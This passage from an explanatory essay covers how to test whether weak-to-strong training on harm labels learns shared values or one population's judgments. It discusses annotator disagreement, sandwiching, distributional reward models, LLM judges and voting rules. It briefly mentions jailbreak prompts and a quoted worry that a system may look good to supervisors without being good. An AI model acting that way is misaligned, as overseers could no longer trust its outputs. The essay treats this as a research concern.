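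### If there is nothing beyond the judgments

The objection so far is that a student may predict people's judgments without learning what those judgments are about. Some philosophers would reject this distinction because they deny *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about what is good or bad that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, a student that predicts informed judgments about tricking the mother hasn't missed anything. Agreement with the right population is then alignment, at least in judgment, and the open question is whose judgments count.

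Gabriel thinks the dispute over moral facts matters less in practice than it seems. Whether or not such facts exist, developers can only align an AI with somebody's *beliefs* about value. A realist can welcome this if the beliefs match the facts. Others can welcome it because shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate and stay stable. Even someone who had discovered the moral truth couldn't expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

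Even if there are no moral facts, some gold labels are still wrong. Crushing slow-release tablets is dangerous on any theory of ethics, so the worker who preferred the jam reply for the mother's safety made a mistake. It also becomes more important that each label expresses a judgment at all, because if there is nothing to align with except people's judgments, a label from someone who had no view gives a student model nothing to get right. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes.

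The choice of population remains, and the possible answers differ widely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it may often be better to choose annotators from the people most directly affected by a harm. When people disagree sharply, one might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. For the jam reply, this would probably mean asking older people whose relatives manage their medicine. Gabriel considers principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, so that they might turn out to be the mother or the son. He also considers voting and public discussion. Doctors could claim a say because they know the risks, as could carers, who live with the problem.

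*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same question about users, namely whether an assistant should serve only the person who talks to it or also consider others. In the jam recipe example, the user wants the recipe and his mother isn't part of the conversation. Any answer rests on a value judgment about expertise, fairness or who has the most at stake. Taking that judgment from the workers' labels would assume that the workers were the right people to ask.

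The same student, giving the same answers, could therefore be well or badly aligned depending on whose judgments ought to count. If they are the judgments of the 20 or so people behind most of HH-RLHF, a student that predicts them almost perfectly has learned nearly all there is to know about which reply is less harmful. But the score is very little evidence of alignment if the judgments that should count are those of older people who might find medicine in their jam, because the preference pairs don't show whether any of the workers were in that group.

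## How can an experiment separate shared values from one population's judgments?

New experiments could collect the information missing from HH-RLHF's single labels. Much of the extra work would be on the test set, which is usually far smaller than the training set.

### Keep every annotator's label

Suppose five people label each of 1,000 test pairs and the researchers keep all 5,000 labels. At least four of the five agree on 700 pairs, and they split three to two on the other 300.

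On the 700 agreed pairs, accuracy and PGR are suitable measures. If the supervisor matches the majority on 525 of them, the student on 588 and the ceiling on 609, the PGR is 63 / 84 = 0.75. On the 300 contested pairs, two of the five annotators rejected the "correct" reply, so a more informative measure is how close a model's predicted vote share is to the actual share. Suppose three of five people prefer reply A, and one student predicts 55% while another predicts 95%. Accuracy counts both as right, but the first has a squared error of (0.55 − 0.60)² = 0.0025 and the second has an error of 0.1225.

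Five votes are a crude way to sort pairs, though, because at least four of five randomly chosen people will agree 37.5% of the time even when the population is evenly divided. Also, every contested pair has a 40% or 60% share by definition, so a model that always predicts 50% gets a squared error of only 0.01 without having learned anything. Researchers can avoid the second problem by asking five new people about each of the 300 contested pairs and scoring the models against the new votes, which takes another 1,500 labels. Even a perfect model will then show some error because five votes are a small sample. If the true share is 60%, this error averages 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048.

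A split vote may not reflect values at all, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators a small subset of items again, with different wording or with the replies in the opposite order. Repeating 100 of the 1,000 pairs for all five annotators would add only 500 labels. Screening annotators in advance can't replace this check, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings. It is still unclear how much checking is enough.

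### Ask two populations about the same items

Older people who take medicine every day may judge the jam reply differently from people who care for a parent. To test whether a student has learned only the carers' view, researchers could have both groups label the same 10,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. They would use each group's labels to train a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model, then score all six models against both groups' test labels.

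If the carers' student also beats its supervisor when scored against the older people's labels, some of what it learned is common to both groups. If it beats its supervisor on the carers' labels but does worse than its supervisor on the older people's, it has probably learned the carers' answers to the items the groups disagree on, as in the made-up example of populations A and B. The experiment also needs a ceiling trained on the older people's labels for comparison, because one group may answer less consistently and be harder for any model to predict.

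With a few dozen annotators, individual habits can look like a difference between groups. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by randomly splitting the carers in half and treating the halves as separate populations. If a student model typically loses 1 point when the labels come from the other half, and 6 points when they come from the older people, about 5 points are associated with the change of group.

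The full design needs 12,000 extra labels. A smaller version collects the second group's labels only for the 2,000 test pairs, but it gives no second ceiling. In both versions, the researchers must record who gave each label, because infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares, as Halpern and colleagues point out. For example, if 100 people split 60 to 40 on each of two pairs, the same 60 may have formed the majority both times, or the majorities may have overlapped only partly.

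Even if carers and older people agreed, that would show only what the two groups have in common. Both could overlook the same harm, and a third group might disagree with them.

### Give the gold labellers more time and better information

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested using real people as the supervisors, which led to experiments called *sandwiching*. The model sits between two groups of people. It can outperform its supervisors, but others who know more, or have better access to the facts, can check the result. For example, people who have read only a paper's abstract might train a model to answer questions about the paper, while people who have read all of it supply the gold labels.

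In an experiment on harm, workers could label each pair in 30 seconds to produce the weak labels. A panel would then read a pharmacist's notes, discuss the pair and give the gold label. The most useful test items are those on which the two labels differ. Suppose there are 100 of them. A student that perfectly simulates the hurried workers would match none of the panel's labels on these items. A student that matches 70, with a standard error of about 4.6 points, matches the panel's label much more often than the kind of label it was trained on.

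However, some of the hurried labels will have been careless mistakes, and a student that averages out such mistakes would match the panel on those items without any medical knowledge. Giving a second panel the same extra time but no pharmacist's notes would show how many labels change without new facts.

The choice of panel also matters, because experts bring values as well as knowledge. In DICES, Google's safety experts often rated conversations unsafe that most of the crowd rated safe. A pharmacist knows what a sudden dose does to the body but has no special authority on whether a son may deceive his mother. If the workers who first labeled the items in a hurry reconsider them instead, the population stays the same, so a changed label is more likely to come from the facts or the discussion than from different values.

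Good gold labels of this kind take a lot of expert time. If three experts each spend five minutes on each of 2,000 pairs, they need 500 hours in total. A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* makes a more basic objection, that the most likely failure is a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The reader doubts that people understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right questions. Sandwiching can show that a student avoids mistakes the panel can recognise, but not that it avoids mistakes that also fool the panel.

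### Predict the spread of judgments

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, so a reply that everyone finds acceptable can score the same as one that half of the annotators love and half hate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had the model predict a range of scores for each reply instead. In one version, it predicts a mean and a spread, and the chance that somebody prefers reply A is:

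P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If A's mean is one point higher, the probability is 92% when both spreads are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2.

The researchers used these ranges to calculate how much of the variation in scores depends on the text of the reply. They attribute the rest to *hidden context*, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the model. On HH-RLHF, the text accounted for 89% of the variation when the model trained on the helpfulness labels, 77% when it trained on the harmlessness labels, and 53% when it trained on both, although the model had no information that the workers had followed two sets of instructions. So researchers can use the method to detect when a gold set mixes different criteria. But random mistakes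 also count as hidden context, so a low percentage doesn't prove that people's values conflict.

The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested this on pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing harm. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of labels scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. One version of their method scored it higher in 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each reply's predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness pairs was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

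*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicted how each annotator would rate a comment. The data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model bases its predictions on the comment's text and the annotator's earlier ratings and background. A user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, and reports the verdict of the median jury.

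Juries chosen by 18 moderators of online communities reached a different verdict from a standard model on 14% of comments. On the toxicity scale from 0 to 4, predictions of the chosen jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, while the standard model's single rating was off by 1.05. An error of 0.62 is still large when "not toxic" and "slightly toxic" are one point apart. Each person had rated only about 30 comments on average, so the modeled jurors only roughly approximate real people. Gordon and colleagues leave the choice of jurors to the user.

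Halpern and colleagues match the vote shares without modelling individuals, by training several reward models and giving each one a weight. If 60% of annotators prefer reply A, models with about 60% of the total weight should score it higher, a property they call *pairwise calibration*. They add the models one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one side could. That is a weak baseline, because a model that always picks the majority has a squared error of 0.16 on an item with a 60% majority, while an ordinary reward model that reports a probability of 60% has none.

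A weak-to-strong experiment could use any of these methods to train the supervisor, student and ceiling, then measure the gap by squared error:

PGR = (supervisor's error − student's error) / (supervisor's error − ceiling's error)

If the weak supervisor's error is 0.10, the student's is 0.07 and the strong ceiling's is 0.05, the PGR is 0.6. The extra error from having only five votes is the same on average for all three models, so it cancels out of the formula. A high PGR would show that the student had not simply learned the majority's side. But a model that perfectly predicts a 60–40 split is still a human simulator that models a crowd instead of one person.

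### Check the model judges

In several studies described earlier, researchers used GPT-4 or a reward model to judge which replies were better. Researchers usually check such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with the majority of human annotators. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong with this check when more than one answer is reasonable. It builds on *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), which also starts by separating meaningful differences between annotators from errors.

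Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose reply A and 40 choose reply B. Perhaps 60 accept only A and 40 accept only B. Or perhaps 20 accept only A and the other 80 would accept either reply, but have to pick one and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even when nobody makes a mistake. Letting annotators mark every acceptable reply, or adding an option for "both", solves this problem.

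In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more in finding a good judge than changing the measure of agreement did. One rating per item was as good as three if the annotators had a full set of options. The researchers also compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by agreement with the majority, but Mistral Small ranked first by some measures that compare the whole distribution of ratings. The human raters of these comments had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume which other answers the raters would have accepted.

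A weak-to-strong study that uses a model judge should test the judge on the task it will do. If the judge has to estimate vote shares, the study should measure how accurately it estimates them, not how often it agrees with the majority.

### Run a task with checkable answers alongside

A low PGR on harm labels may be due to a poor training method or noisy labels rather than to values. To check, researchers can run the same models and method on a control task that resembles the harm task but has checkable answers. For instance, workers could compare pairs of replies to medical questions, where one reply in each pair contains a factual error and a pharmacist writes the answer key.

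Suppose students recover 60% of the gap on these pairs and 10% on the harm pairs. If the label noise and the size of the gap are similar, the method alone can't explain the difference. Researchers can also score the students against both the facts and the workers' choices to see how often they copy the workers' false beliefs.

The control works only if the other task is value-laden. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a strong model's answers instead of labelling them. After the strong model revised its answers, its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which they describe as an alignment task. But IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Both tasks therefore have checkable answers, and the experiment would need a third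 task, on harm or ethics, to show anything about values.

No control task matches the task it is compared with in every respect. Pretraining text may cover one of the two much better, which would make that task easier for reasons unrelated to the labels.

### What to report, and how many items it takes

Researchers should report the accuracies of all three models alongside the PGR, because the PGR doesn't show how wide the gap between supervisor and ceiling is. They should also report intervals, estimated by repeatedly resampling the test items and training runs and recalculating the PGR. If the interval for the gap includes zero, the PGR isn't worth reporting.

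Measuring a small gap precisely requires a very large test set. If two models give different labels on 20% of items, the difference between their accuracies on n items has a standard error of about √(0.20 / n). Suppose the gap is 2.5 points and the researchers want to measure the student's gain with a standard error of a tenth of that, or 0.25 points. They need 0.20 / 0.0025² = 32,000 items.

| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Standard error equal to a tenth of the gap | Test items needed |
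|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 8,000 |
| 2.5 points | 0.25 points | 32,000 |
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 200,000 |

With five annotators per item, 32,000 items require 160,000 labels, about as many as there are comparisons in all of HH-RLHF. An experiment would need far fewer labels if it used models that are further apart. These figures are optimistic because they leave out uncertainty about the size of the gap, and extra items don't reduce the variation between training runs.

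To help readers judge the models' accuracies, researchers can set one annotator's labels aside and score them against the same gold labels. A model can exceed this benchmark, often called a human ceiling, without having better judgment than people. If 80% of a population prefers the same reply in each pair, two random annotators agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular reply agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time. In MultiPref, the more popular choice received only 63% of the votes on average, so even a model that always picked it would match a random annotator only about 63% of the time.

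### Whose judgments, and combined how?

All of these designs require somebody to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The paper uses rankings from 23 voters to show how much the method of combination can matter. Suppose those voters are annotators ranking three replies to the son. Reply A tells him to use the jam, reply B declines, and reply C explains the danger of crushing tablets and leaves the decision to him.

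| Number of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the *Borda count*, a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Reply C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under *instant runoff*, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the replies two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The rule breaks it by ignoring the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, so B wins.

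Each reply wins under one of the rules, even though the annotators' rankings stay the same. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule for combining rankings either breaks one of a few reasonable conditions or lets a single person dictate the result. One of these conditions is that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two.

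Asking only about pairs of replies doesn't avoid the problem, because a reward model still has to combine the answers into a score for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks replies by the Borda count. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users and seriously harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to identify the reply that would do the most good on average, because they don't record how much each choice matters to each person.

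In considering whom to ask, Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect. Researchers could draw a representative sample of these people, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let them elect representatives. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether experienced annotators should count for more than others.

Some choices are better than others, even though no rule is perfect. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a principled choice would probably be fairer and more widely accepted than an ad hoc one, and that a more varied group is less likely to miss something important. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values. Researchers can defend asking older people about hidden medicine on the grounds that they bear the risk, without claiming that their votes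 reveal a moral truth.

Researchers can choose the population and the voting rule before they see any scores, explain their reasons, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. If the same training method scores highest on labels from older people, carers and doctors, the result doesn't depend on which of those groups is chosen. If the ranking of methods changes, readers can see which group's judgments the conclusion depends on.
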